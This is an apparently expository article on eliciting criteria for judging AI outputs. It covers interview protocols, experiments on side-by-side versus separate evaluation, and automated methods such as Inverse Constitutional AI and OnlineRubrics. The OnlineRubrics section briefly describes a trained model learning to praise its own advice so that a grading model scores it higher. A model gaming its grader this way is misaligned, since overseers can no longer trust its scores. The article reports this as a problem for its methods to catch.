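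Triads are harder for the judge than pairs. Yorke cites researchers who found that people had great difficulty comparing tastes in triads, because they forgot the earlier samples and their palates tired. Three long chatbot answers could strain a judge's memory too. Yorke also cites clinicians who turned to pairs because some clients could say how two acquaintances differed but could not start by saying how they were alike. With pairs, however, people tend to give the dictionary opposite of a word instead of the contrast they have in mind.

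The order of the triads may also matter. Bender suspected that people give their important constructs first, so a triad that repeats two elements from the previous one will bring out something trivial. He tested this with 60 junior social workers, who produced 600 constructs, and found a modest tendency in that direction. Yorke doubts Bender's statistical measure of importance but accepts the basic reasoning. In his own interviews, people seemed to get stuck on some triads, and switching to a completely new one often helped.

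### Asking for a difference or an opposite

Once a judge has said what two answers have in common, the interviewer can ask either how the third answer differs from them (the difference method) or what the opposite of their shared quality is (the opposite method). Suppose answers A and B are short, while C is long and full of jargon. If the interviewer asks how C differs, the judge may produce the construct "short versus full of jargon", which has no sensible place for a long, plain answer. The judge will probably say "long" if asked for the opposite of "short". Mismatched constructs turn up in real interviews, and Yorke gives the examples "clever versus anti-social" and "artistic versus happy-go-lucky".

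Franz Epting and two colleagues compared the methods in 1971, in an experiment that Yorke describes. They collected 12 constructs from each of 43 female undergraduates, 20 of whom answered the opposite question and 23 the difference question. Five days later, each student received her own 24 poles as separate labels and assigned each label to half of 22 elements. If two poles are true opposites, few elements should get both labels or neither, so the researchers counted a construct as two-ended if no more than 6 of the 22 elements did. By this test, 73% of the constructs from the opposite question were two-ended, which means more than a quarter of the supposed opposites failed. The difference question produced 57%, and a construct would pass about 4% of the time if its labels were assigned at random.

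Two experiments published in 2000 favoured the difference question in other respects. One compared triads and a difference question with pairs and an opposite question, so it alone could not show whether the wording or the number of elements was responsible for the results. The other used triads throughout and changed only the wording. The difference question produced more differentiated constructs, that is, people's ratings on one construct were less like their ratings on the others. It also led to fewer first-named poles that were positive, and to contrasting poles that were less socially undesirable.

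The opposite question seems to steer people towards praise and its negation, such as "helpful versus unhelpful". A rubric made up of such pairs would barely explain what makes an answer good. However, part of the difference question's apparent advantage may come from mismatched constructs. Ratings on "short versus full of jargon" could differ from those on every other row simply because the judge is switching between length and jargon. Neither the 1971 experiment nor those of 2000 measured how many of a person's real criteria each question elicited.

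An elicitor can get the benefit of both questions by asking first how the outputs differ and then for opposites. If the judge says that A and B are short and C is full of jargon, the elicitor can ask for the opposite of "short" and then the opposite of "full of jargon". This turns one muddled construct, "short versus full of jargon", into two usable ones, "short versus long" and "full of jargon versus plain".

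Marketing researchers have tested larger changes of method. Bech-Larsen and Nielsen (1999), in *A comparison of five elicitation techniques for elicitation of attributes*, asked what consumers look for in vegetable oil. The techniques differed in several ways, but the choice between them had fairly little effect on the results. Another experiment compared the repertory grid with free elicitation, in which people name whatever attributes come to mind. Free elicitation produced more attributes in less time, although more of them were abstract, and both methods produced much the same basic categories. So it would be sensible to ask the judge for an ordinary list before starting the comparisons. Shoppers can probably say what they want from cooking oil more easily than a judge can explain a preference between two health answers, so the comparisons may add more in the judge's case.

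### "How do these differ?" and "Which is better?"

Asking how outputs differ invites plain description, such as "milk-based versus non milk-based" in the toddler drinks study. The repertory grid manual advises interviewers to discard constructs irrelevant to the study's purpose, such as hair colour in a clinical interview. With AI outputs, asking the judge whether a difference matters is better than guessing, because a numbered list may be decoration to one judge and essential to another.

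Asking "Which is better, and why?" produces reasons the judge cares about, but only the reasons for that choice, and often only one or two of them. Lesterhuis, van Daal and colleagues (2018), in *When Teachers Compare Argumentative Texts*, had 27 Flemish teachers choose between pairs of student essays and briefly explain each decision. The researchers sorted the reasons into nine aspects of writing. Together the teachers mentioned all nine, but each explanation covered only 2.44 on average, and some were a single word. Organisation appeared in 61% of the explanations and argumentation in 59%, together making up about half of all mentions. Only 5% of the explanations referred to the essay's audience. At that rate, a teacher who explained ten choices would have about a 40% chance of mentioning the audience at least once.

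Some people habitually give fuller reasons than others. *Validity of Comparative Judgment Scores* (Lesterhuis, Bouwer and colleagues, 2022) analysed explanations from 64 assessors, this time using seven aspects. The 21 assessors in a "narrowly focused" group named an average of 1.38 aspects per explanation, while the nine in the broadest group named 3.04. Neither experience nor occupation explained who belonged to which group. The narrow group may have judged by fewer criteria or may have written less. We can't tell which from written explanations alone, but an interviewer can at least ask, "What else?"

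Some judges give no reason for their choice. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026), creative professionals chose between AI-generated designs and then described their reasons, but the dataset contains 5,940 choices and only 3,675 written responses. The professionals also rated the designs on separate scales, which revealed differences that a choice alone would hide. For one set of advertising tasks, two image models scored almost the same for following the prompt (4.00 and 4.03) but 3.90 and 2.97 for visual appeal.

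Judges explaining a choice also tend to leave out what the rejected answer did well. A judge who picks a long, correct answer over a short, wrong one will probably mention the error and not the length, even if they would have liked the chosen answer to be shorter. A simple follow-up is to ask what the rejected answer did better.

### A teacher and seven medicine dispensers

Isaksson Persson and Hartell used a repertory grid interview to find out the reasons for a teacher's choices. The teacher, who taught science and technology to pupils aged 10 to 16 in Sweden, had taken part in an exercise where judges compared pictures of medicine dispensers that pupils had designed, and software turned the choices into a ranking. The Swedish judges' written comments were brief, such as "B is better organized".

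For the interview, the researchers chose five dispensers from the top ten of the ranking and two from the bottom ten. Two of the teacher's constructs received identical ratings. One contrasted giving the user an overview with not meeting all the criteria, and the other contrasted meeting the criteria with lacking an overview. The researchers took this to mean that both constructs were similarly important to the teacher. But since "overview" appears in both, the teacher may well have named one criterion twice, as the judge seemed to do in the health grid.

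The interview made the word "overview" more concrete. When comparing the two highest-ranked dispensers, the teacher explained that they had the same construction, but one had a dark lid, so the user could not see inside. The teacher's "overview" partly meant a transparent lid, which a comment like "B provides a better overview" would not have revealed.

The constructs roughly reproduced the teacher's own ranking of the seven dispensers, but the ratings tied the first with the third, and one from the top ten with one from the bottom ten. The teacher ranked the two dispensers in each pair differently, so either the grid lacked a criterion or the ratings were too coarse. This was a pilot with one informant, and the teacher was interviewed after the original comparisons, so some of these reasons may have been worked out during the interview.

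### Experts interviewed about AI outputs

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger effort, with several hundred hours of interviews across fields such as healthcare and finance. Senior practitioners assessed the same AI outputs and explained their reasoning. The interviewers asked about the cues the experts had noticed, comparisons, and counterfactuals (how the judgement would change if the output or situation were different), and did not rely on abstract principles.

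Experts from different professions tended to work in a similar order. They decided what kind of response the request called for, checked how the model had handled the request's assumptions, looked for field-specific signs of quality, and then judged the response as a whole. A small internal team turned the transcripts into written standards, each with a rating scale and a space for reasons, and revised them until outside experts could apply them consistently.

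The group tested the approach on AI answers about the news. For neutrality, the experts' agreement on held-out examples had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People who had not written the standards could therefore apply them fairly consistently. But this is weak evidence that the standards are complete, because two experts can apply an incomplete list in the same way. The group also did not compare its interview questions with simpler ones, so it is unclear how much the counterfactuals contributed.

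One clear advantage of counterfactual questions is that they can help people name problems that don't appear in any answer in the session. For example, someone asked "What would make you reject this answer?" might mention a leaked diagnosis.

### A short protocol

The following order suits one judge and a set of answers to the same prompt.

1. Ask the judge to list what they look for. This takes a few minutes and shows which criteria the comparisons add.
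2. Show two answers and ask how they are alike and how they differ. Pairs are easier to remember than triads, but include an occasional triad for variety. Leave the question of which is better until later, because a judge who has already chosen may only defend the choice.
3. Ask for the opposite of each quality the judge names, so that both ends belong to the same scale.
4. Ask which end the judge prefers and for an example from the answers. Set the construct aside if the judge has no preference, and use the example to define the criterion if they do.
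5. Ask which answer is better and why. Then ask what else mattered, what the other answer did better, and what would reverse the verdict, since the first reason is seldom the only one.
6. Have the judge rate every answer on each new construct, with "not applicable" as an option. The ratings show whether the judge uses the construct in the way its name suggests.
7. Keep the earlier constructs out of sight and change both answers for the next comparison. Stop when several comparisons in a row add nothing, and try a few more on another day in case the judge was only tired.
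8. Look for rows and columns that nearly match. For two similar rows, find an answer that might separate them. For two similar columns, ask the judge how those answers differ.

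## What side-by-side judgement leaves out

Comparing two answers changes what a judge notices about each. A judge who would object to an invented source in a single answer may not mention it if both answers contain one. A criterion can therefore stay hidden even when the outputs vary widely and the elicitor asks good questions.

### Flaws that both answers share

A flaw in both answers cancels out, so ignoring it is sensible if the judge only has to pick the better one.

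People seem to go on discounting shared features after they have chosen. Houston and Sherman (1995), in *Cancellation and Focus*, had people choose between pairs of items. In some pairs the items shared their good features and had different bad ones, and in others the reverse. Participants then evaluated both the chosen and the rejected items. They thought better of items from the pairs with shared bad features, as if the bad features had stopped counting. A second experiment found the same advantage whether people saw the items side by side or one after the other, so showing answers in sequence is unlikely to prevent the problem.

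Suppose two health answers both cite journal articles that don't exist, but one is short and the other is friendly. The judge may talk about length and friendliness and give both answers good ratings. Anyone who trusted those ratings would conclude that invented sources hardly matter to this judge.

The evidence for cancellation is mixed. *Cancellation and Focus Model of Choice and Preferences for Political Candidates* (1998) found it with politicians, where people rated identical descriptions differently depending on which candidate appeared beside them. *Choosing the Hard Way*, a University of Oregon thesis, did not find it when 435 students rated two similar restaurants. Elicitors should treat cancellation as a risk that may not occur in every comparison.

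Asking how two answers are alike, as in the protocol above, helps only if the judge notices the shared flaw. Medin, Goldstone and Markman (1995) describe an experiment in which people compared simple drawings. People usually mentioned the difference when one drawing had only white circles and the other included a black one, but they seldom listed it as a similarity when both had only white circles.

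Very common flaws are especially likely to go unmentioned for this reason. If 95% of a chatbot's answers fail to say when to see a doctor, both answers will have this flaw in about 90% of random pairs.

### Features that only one answer has

When people compare two things, they match up the corresponding parts, a process called structural alignment. Lindemann and Markman (1996), in *Alignability and Attribute Importance in Choice*, illustrate it with a dog and a cat. Barking versus meowing is an alignable difference because each animal has its own version of the same property, the noise it makes. Fetching is a nonalignable difference because the cat does nothing that corresponds to it.

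Lindemann and Markman tested whether people overlook important information just because only one option has it. They asked 56 people to choose a college for a younger sibling from each of four pairs of fictitious descriptions. Each pair had two alignable differences, such as the housing at each college, and two nonalignable ones, such as a remark about teaching quality that appeared in only one description. They rotated the sentences so that each served as both kinds of difference. Thirty-two participants typed a short reason after each choice, and the other 24 thought aloud as they chose.

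Each person could mention up to eight differences of each kind. People who typed their reasons mentioned an average of 2.94 alignable differences and 1.81 nonalignable ones. People who thought aloud mentioned more of both, averaging 5.96 and 3.66. They also mentioned more alignable differences than nonalignable ones on the topics that other participants had rated as more important, averaging 3.17 and 1.58.

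One participant compared two colleges on how accessible the teachers were and how many programmes each offered, and said the two were "just really similar". The participant never mentioned that one college had an excellent academic reputation or that the other strongly emphasised teaching, although Columbia students rated both topics among the most important.

A topic's importance had no clear effect on how often people mentioned it. This may be because the topics were too similar in importance. The lowest-rated "important" topic scored 3.75 out of 5, and the highest-rated "unimportant" one scored 3.60.

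The same thing could easily happen with AI outputs. Suppose a user asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore back, and the judge sees two answers.

| Property | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 90 words | 200 words |
| Tone | Friendly | Formal |
| Bleeding risk with warfarin, a blood thinner | Not mentioned | Warns about it |

Both answers have a length and a tone, so the judge can compare those directly. To see the third difference, the judge has to remember B's warning and check whether A includes it. The judge may say only that A is shorter and friendlier, and the elicitor will then record length and tone as the criteria and miss the warning, which could prevent a serious injury.

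A general warning not to favour shared measures may not help. Medin and colleagues describe a 1974 experiment by Slovic and MacPhillamy in which people judged pairs of students. Both students had a score for one shared skill, such as English, and each had a second score for something measured only in that student. People gave much more weight to the shared skill, and telling them not to favour it did not reduce the effect.

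It is probably better to ask a question that applies to both answers, such as "What does each one say about other medicines?" The warning then becomes an alignable difference. But the elicitor has to notice the warning first, or check every item in each answer against the other answer.

Choosing an expert judge may also help. Lindemann and Markman cite a study in which bicycle experts were more likely than novices to consider missing information. Similarly, a pharmacist who expects any answer about ibuprofen to mention blood thinners doesn't need answer B as a reminder.

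### Judging answers together and alone

Judges see the options side by side in joint evaluation and one at a time in separate evaluation. Hsee (1996) showed in *The Evaluability Hypothesis* that these methods can produce opposite preferences.

Hsee asked 116 students to imagine they were music students who wanted a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both were willing to pay more for the larger one. Students who saw only one offered more on average if it was the smaller one. The difference between the separate groups was weak evidence by itself, since a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. But the change in preference between joint and separate evaluation was highly significant (t = 4.56, p < 0.001).

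Hsee's explanation is that some properties are hard to evaluate without a comparison. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows a torn cover is bad. Seeing both dictionaries makes the number of entries meaningful, so it influences the price more.

*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes a later experiment that tested this explanation by changing how much people knew. In it, 202 students priced two CD players. One held 5 discs and had a distortion rating of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had a rating of 0.01%. All the students knew that lower distortion meant better sound. In half of the conditions, students also saw the range for most players on the market, from 0.002% to 0.012%.

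| What students knew about distortion | How they saw the players | Average price, better sound | Average price, more discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower is better | Together | $228 | $204 |
| Lower is better | Alone | $212 | $256 |
| Lower is better, and the usual range | Together | $222 | $186 |
| Lower is better, and the usual range | Alone | $222 | $177 |

Students given the range preferred the player with the better sound whether or not they saw both players, while the preference of students without it depended on whether they saw both. This suggests that an elicitor can reduce the difference between joint and separate judgements by telling the judge what is normal, such as how many possible causes a typical answer about a cough lists.

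### Differences that users may never notice

A judge who sees two chatbot answers side by side may overestimate how much the difference between them matters to users, who normally see one answer at a time. Hsee and Zhang (2004) call this kind of overestimate distinction bias, in a paper of that title. They asked 249 students to imagine that they had written a book of poems and were selling it on campus. Some students predicted how happy they would be with each of four sales figures. Others saw a single figure and rated how they would feel, from 1 (extremely unhappy) to 9 (extremely happy).

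| Copies sold | Average rating, all four seen together | Average rating, one seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who saw all the figures thought selling 240 copies would make them much happier than selling 80. Students who saw only one figure were about equally happy with 80, 160 or 240, but much less happy with none. Those who compared the figures therefore exaggerated the effect of selling more copies and underestimated the difference between selling none and selling some.

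Another of Hsee and Zhang's experiments used real experiences rather than imagined sales. The two options were to recall a failure while eating a 15-gram chocolate, or to recall a success while eating a 5-gram one. Of the students who could compare the options, 65% chose the failure and the larger chocolate. But among students who were assigned one option, those who recalled a success were happier, at 2.41 against −0.71 on a scale from −4 to 4.

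The poem result held up in 2021, when Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of the original experiments in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* and found the same pattern for book sales. FORRT's replication database entry, *Distinction Bias*, records the project's overall outcome as mixed. When Hsee and Zhang replaced sales with grades from A to D, however, joint and separate ratings were almost identical, presumably because students already knew how good each grade was.

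Side-by-side comparison can fill an elicitor's list of criteria with differences of degree. A judge who compares an answer listing seven home remedies for a cough with one listing nine may call the second more thorough, although neither would seem thin to someone reading it alone. The judge may also treat the difference between no advice about seeing a doctor and some advice as just one more step in thoroughness, even though that step could matter more than all the others to a user with a serious illness.

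One way to check what side-by-side judgement leaves out is to show each answer alone to a different judge and ask what is good or bad about it. Asking the same judge later is less reliable because, as Hsee and colleagues point out, people may remember earlier options and compare them with the current one. Someone who rates twenty answers in a row is still partly comparing them.

### Minimum standards and vetoes

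Choices between two answers contain little information about criteria that are thresholds or vetoes. A judge with a threshold may, for example, reject any answer about a persistent cough that names fewer than two warning signs of serious illness. A judge with a veto may reject any answer that reveals someone's diagnosis.

Suppose the judge also likes answers with more warning signs, and the pairs are otherwise equal.

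| Warning signs in A | Warning signs in B | Choice | What the choice reveals about the minimum of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | B | Nothing, because both answers pass |
| 0 | 1 | B | Nothing, because both answers fail |
| 1 | 3 | B | Very little, because a judge with no minimum would also choose B |

In the second pair, the judge chooses B but would not want a patient to read either answer. A preference dataset still records B as the chosen response, and a program trained on it may treat B as a good answer.

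The third pair puts the answers on opposite sides of the threshold, but the elicitor still can't tell whether the judge requires a minimum number of warning signs or just prefers more of them. The elicitor would need to make A better in every other way and see whether the judge still rejects it. Even if the judge does, they might just give warning signs a very large weight.

Asking whether a single answer is acceptable is much more direct. If the minimum is somewhere between one and eight warning signs, a consistent judge can reveal it by answering three such questions. For example, if the judge accepts an answer with four signs, accepts an answer with two, and rejects an answer with only one, the minimum is two. The answers should be equally good in other respects, or the judge may reject one for a different reason.

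Serious faults may also count for less when a judge compares options. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment by Lowenthal with two imaginary candidates for Congress. One would create 5,000 jobs but had been convicted of a misdemeanour, and the other would create 1,000 jobs and had a clean record. People who saw both voted for the candidate with the conviction, but people who rated them separately favoured the one with the clean record. Hsee and Zhang cite Willemsen and Keren's finding that negative features have more influence in separate than in joint evaluation. An elicitor who used only comparisons might therefore record a disqualifying fault as a mild dislike.

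Research on shoppers suggests that screening options and choosing among them can be different tasks. Ding, Gaskin and Hauser (2009) review evidence that models of buying are often more accurate when they have two stages, with people first deciding which products to consider and then choosing one. A judge may likewise use one set of criteria to rule answers out and another to choose among the rest.

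Adding a "neither" button to a comparison helps, but a judge who presses it may be rejecting two bad answers or avoiding a difficult choice between two good ones. Dhar (1997) found that people may put off a choice because the options are hard to choose between, even when they like them. The elicitor can find out which reason applies by asking about each answer separately, "Would you let a patient read this?"

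### What comparison does better

Judging one output at a time has serious weaknesses too. People often can't tell how good something is without a point of reference, so their ratings may barely reflect real differences. Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate a university applicant from 0 to 10, varying both the applicant's exam score and what the students knew about the exam.

| What students knew | Score of 1,100 | Score of 1,200 | Score of 1,300 | Score of 1,400 |
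|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average is 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| Scores run from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students who knew only that higher scores were better gave the best and worst possible scores almost the same rating. Anyone relying on those ratings would have thought exam results were unimportant, although the students knew that the exam was a good measure of potential. Seeing two applicants together would have made clear which had the better score.

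The middle row also shows that an apparent threshold may come from information the elicitor provided. Ratings jumped between 1,200 and 1,300 because the students knew the average was 1,250. Similarly, if someone judging health answers learns that a typical answer names three warning signs, they may start to treat three as a minimum.

When people evaluate options separately, they can even favour one that is plainly worse. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw dinnerware sets separately judged a set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than one with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. The preference reversed when people saw both sets together. A comparable mistake with chatbots would be to rate a neat answer with three correct warnings higher than one with the same three, two more correct warnings and a clumsy last sentence.

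A criterion that appears only in comparisons may still matter. Users may not notice that a dose is wrong until they see another answer with the right one, but the error can harm them anyway. A ten-word difference in length may also be noticeable only in comparisons, but it will rarely affect anyone. The elicitor can ask the judge what would happen to a user who received only the worse answer. If the judge can't name any consequence, the criterion probably matters only in side-by-side comparisons.

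### Testing LLM judges for the same effects

The judges in these experiments were people, most of them students. An LLM judge may weigh shared flaws and features found in only one output differently, so developers should test the model they use.

Separate evaluation is easier to arrange with a model than with a person, because a developer can have the model score each answer in a new session, without seeing the others. The same model can then compare the answers in pairs, in both orders in case it favours a position. If answers with lower separate scores often win the direct comparison, the developer can look for what those winners have in common. If they tend to be longer, for example, that suggests the model gives length more weight when it compares answers than when it scores them separately.

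Some disagreement will be random, so the developer should also score the answers separately a second time. If the two rounds of separate scoring disagree about which answer is better in 8% of pairs, but separate scores disagree with direct comparisons in 20%, then comparing the answers side by side probably changes the verdict in a substantial number of cases. If both figures are about 8%, there is little sign that comparing the answers affects the verdict.

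Houston and Sherman's design can serve as a test for cancellation. A developer could take a plainly worded answer that cites an invented source and, in one session, pair it with a short, technical answer that also invents a source. In another session, the developer would pair the original answer with a plainly worded one that has real sources but omits when to see a doctor. After each choice, the model would score the original answer. If that score is consistently higher beside the answer with the same flaw, across many such sets, the model may be discounting flaws that both answers share. The developer should vary the other strengths and flaws too, because the model might rate one partner lower overall, which would make the original answer look better beside it.

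To test whether a model's explanations cover features found in only one answer, the developer can add a drug interaction warning to one of two answers and ask the model to explain its choice. In a second version, the other answer also discusses the drug but wrongly says it is safe. If the model mentions the interaction only in the second version, its explanations can't be relied on to reveal when an important warning is missing.

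## Extracting criteria from many comparisons by machine

An interviewer can take a judge through a few dozen comparisons, but a preference dataset such as Community Alignment contains around 200,000, most of them without an explanation of the choice. Three kinds of program extract criteria from such datasets. One has a language model explain each choice and then tests the explanations on other choices. Another finds recurring patterns in how paired responses differ and then names them. The third writes a rubric by contrasting two responses, usually for developers to use in training a model.

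### Proposing principles and testing them

Constitutional AI is a training method in which a language model judges outputs by a written list of principles, called a constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* starts from the judgements and looks for at most n principles that let a language model reproduce as many of the original choices as possible. The procedure has five steps.

1. A language model reads one pair of responses with the recorded choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". It does this with two different prompts to get a wider range of principles.
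2. A program turns each principle into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and groups similar principles into clusters.
3. The program picks one principle from each cluster at random and drops the rest as duplicates.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair. It votes for the first response or the second, or marks the principle as not relevant.
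5. The program discards principles that don't help to predict the choices, and those relevant to less than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top few, five in most of the experiments.

A language model then judges pairs with the finished list in its instructions. The list's reconstruction accuracy is the share of held-out choices that the model predicts correctly.

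The researchers first tried the method on synthetic data built from criteria they had made up. Each dataset had three principles, with ten pairs per principle. In one, the choices favored cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry, because a language model should have no strong view on these. In another, the choices favored truthful, helpful and polite answers, and a third reversed those choices. The researchers also used AlpacaEval, a set of human choices between chatbot answers, both in its original form and with every choice reversed.

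| Dataset | Agreement without a list | Agreement with the extracted list |
|---|---|---|
| Cats, green and lemon | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Truthful, helpful and polite | 100% | 92.2% |
| The same choices reversed | 0% | 84.4% |
| AlpacaEval | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| AlpacaEval reversed | 26.9% | 66.4% |

The synthetic tests used GPT-3.5-Turbo and the AlpacaEval figures come from GPT-4o. Current models would probably follow a list of principles better. The synthetic tests also had no held-out data, since the model judged the same 30 pairs used to generate the list.

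A list with only two of the three principles would score almost as high as 86.7%. It would get 20 pairs right and about half of the other ten by guessing, which makes about 25 out of 30, or 83%. So even when the criteria are known, a high score doesn't show that the list contains all of them.

On the original AlpacaEval choices, the list made GPT-4o slightly worse at predicting what people chose. The model's own judgments already matched most of those choices, and the five written principles were a poorer guide than the unstated criteria behind those judgments. On the reversed choices, the list improved predictions a great deal, but reversing GPT-4o's usual verdicts would have scored higher, at 72.3%.

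Testing and filtering mattered more than any other part of the procedure. Replacing these steps with a random selection of principles reduced agreement from 86.7% to 51.7% on the cats, green and lemon data, and from 66.4% to 40.8% on reversed AlpacaEval. A language model can produce a plausible reason for any single choice, but many of these reasons fail to predict the choices in other pairs.

The method can also describe how groups differ. In PRISM, people born in one region ranked the model Mistral-7B higher than other participants did, and nobody had explained why. The extracted lists suggested that this group liked the model's short responses. Given such a list, GPT-4o reproduced 77% of the group's choices, compared with 58% without a list and 50% with a list from a different group. The test used only 30 pairs, the same ones from which the list was extracted.

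*Inverse Constitutional AI* acknowledges that several different lists of principles may fit the same choices equally well. A principle that predicts a judge's choices may therefore not be one the judge uses. The paper also warns against treating a list without harmful biases as evidence that the dataset contains none.

### Finding patterns before naming them

Movva and colleagues work in the other order. Their program finds recurring differences between paired responses first, and a language model names them afterwards.

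The program starts with an embedding of each response, which has 1,536 numbers, and subtracts one from the other. The result represents how the two responses differ, but the individual numbers mean nothing to a reader. Their sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then rewrites the difference in terms of a few features:

e_A − e_B ≈ Σ zⱼdⱼ

Here e_A and e_B are the embeddings, dⱼ is a fixed pattern of numbers the network has learned for feature j, and zⱼ is the strength of that feature in this pair. A positive zⱼ means response A has more of the feature, and a negative one means B does. The network has 32 features but is limited to an average of about four per pair. To reconstruct thousands of differences under this limit, it has to learn patterns that recur across pairs.

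To name a feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the responses. It does this five times with different examples. A smaller model then uses each description to judge which response has more of the feature in 300 other pairs. The program keeps the description whose labels best match the network's own values, and drops the feature if even that match is not statistically significant. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features pass. The network uses the other 12 or so as well, but the language model could not name them reliably, so any criteria they represent stay hidden.

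The last step uses the judges' choices. For each named feature, a logistic regression estimates

Pr(A wins) = σ(α + βⱼzⱼ + γℓ)

where ℓ is the difference in word count and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If βⱼ is positive, a response with more of feature j tends to win against one of equal length. Without the γℓ term, anything that tends to make a response longer would look like a preference in any dataset where longer responses usually win. The cost is that the judges' taste for length itself drops out of the list of features and has to be read from γ.

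For example, the method found that refusing a request lowers a response's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points on LMArena, a site where visitors vote between answers from two chatbots. Many of the refused requests were harmful, so the votes contain a preference for answers that help with something dangerous, which a judge would be unlikely to state in an interview.

### How much of the judges' choices the features predict

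Movva and colleagues compared their features with a reward model, which they treated as an estimate of the best possible prediction. They measured both by AUC, the probability that a model gives response A a better chance of winning in a pair that A won than in a pair that A lost. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. Across five datasets, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. The features achieved 67% of the reward model's gain over 0.5 when that share was calculated for each dataset and then averaged.

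That average covers a wide range, from 93% on LMArena to 30% on HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. On HH-RLHF, the reward model reached 0.789, the features reached 0.587, and a simpler model that used the full embeddings, with no autoencoder, reached 0.647. About 70% of the features' shortfall therefore arises before the autoencoder is applied, and better names for the features would not recover it. Either the embeddings lack the information or the simpler model can't use it.

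The 67% figure measures predictive power, not the share of criteria found. A few common criteria can supply most of that power while many rarer ones supply almost none. Increasing the number of features from 32 to 128 raised the number of distinct, nameable features in Community Alignment from 24 to 72, but did not improve prediction on average across the datasets. The extra features may be differences that judges ignore or ones that matter only in a few pairs, and we can't tell which from predictive accuracy.

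Some annotators in Community Alignment had written down their reasons, which the method never used. A language model checked 5,000 of these explanations against the four features most active in each pair, and 60.4% matched at least one. Only 33.3% matched at least one of four randomly chosen inactive features, so the active features capture some of what people say they care about. The 33.3% match rate also suggests that many features are broad. About 40% of the explanations matched none of the active features, but some of these were brief or vague, so not all of them indicate a missing criterion.

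A pooled list can also be wrong about an individual. Annotators in Community Alignment strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs overall, but the researchers estimate that 18% of them had the opposite preference. A developer who applied the dataset's criteria to one of those people would be right that format matters to them but wrong about which format they prefer.

Movva and colleagues also ran *Inverse Constitutional AI* on five datasets and compared its top ten principles for each with the top ten features from their own method. Of the 50 from each method, 43 features and 28 principles significantly predicted choices. When one regression included both sets, 34 features and 21 principles remained significant, so each method had found things the other had missed. The principles tended to be general, such as answering the question with specifics, and did not include the LMArena voters'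 dislike of refusals. On a safety dataset, however, eight of the ten principles but only four of the ten features remained significant in the joint regression.

### Writing rubrics from chosen and rejected responses

Both methods so far produce one list of criteria for a whole dataset. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) produces a separate rubric for every prompt. A language model reads the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. It first copies explicit instructions from the prompt, such as a limit on the number of paragraphs, and labels them hard rules. It then lists concrete reasons why the chosen response is better and turns each one into a general principle. A reason such as "Correctly stated that Zeus is a myth" must be reworded, because the model is told not to name particular facts, people or topics in any criterion.

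The principles, unlike the hard rules, depend on the contrast, so they are subject to all the limits of comparison. If a user asks for a publication date, the hard rules will require one even if neither response gives it.

A model then judges the same pair using the rubric, and the program keeps the rubric only if the model picks the response recorded as chosen. This check is lenient because a rubric would pass half the time if the model guessed, and a rubric with one good criterion could pass even if several others were irrelevant.

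Liu and colleagues used the surviving rubrics to train two small models, one that writes a rubric from the prompt alone and one that judges with it. The 8-billion-parameter versions together averaged 70.1 on tests that measure agreement with known preferences. The best comparable reward model averaged 61.7, and the same base model without the training averaged 57.7. On HealthBench, a test of health answers, the trained pair scored 68.3, and the best alternative of similar size scored 66.9.

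None of these figures measures the effect of contrast alone. The 12.4-point gain over the untrained model might come from the rejected responses, the filter, or practice at writing rubrics. Finding out would require repeating the training with rubrics written without the rejected response.

For the medical and science prompts, several models wrote answers, and existing reward models, rather than people, ranked them. The resulting principles therefore describe what those reward models favour. That may be useful, since a reward model's criteria are also unwritten, but a hospital shouldn't assume that the principles came from doctors.

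### Adding criteria while a model trains

A rubric written before training can't cover every habit a model will pick up. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of self-praise. A model may learn to write "The following advice is the most relevant", and the grading model may accept this as true. The paper's method, OnlineRubrics, looks for new criteria at every training step.

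1. The current model writes eight responses to a prompt, and a control model writes another eight. The control is either the model as it was before training or the version from the previous step.
2. A language model, the extractor, reads one response from each, along with the existing rubric. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into criteria with weights.
3. After eight such comparisons, the extractor merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
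4. A grading model scores the current model's responses on the old and new criteria together, and the training program updates the model.

The instructions forbid the extractor to add criteria from its own knowledge, so each criterion must come from the two responses. But the extractor has no record of which response a person would prefer, so it decides for itself which differences are improvements.

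The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on everyday prompts with human-written rubrics. In the table, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are tests in which a language model compares the trained model's answers with another model's. The last column is the score on human-written rubrics for prompts held out from training.

| Criteria used in training | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | Score on human rubrics |
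|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written only | 46.4% | 52.4% | 61.0 |
| Plus criteria from single responses | 48.1% | 51.1% | 62.9 |
| Plus comparisons with the initial model | 54.0% | 55.7% | 62.7 |
| Plus comparisons with the previous step | 55.0% | 56.5% | 63.2 |

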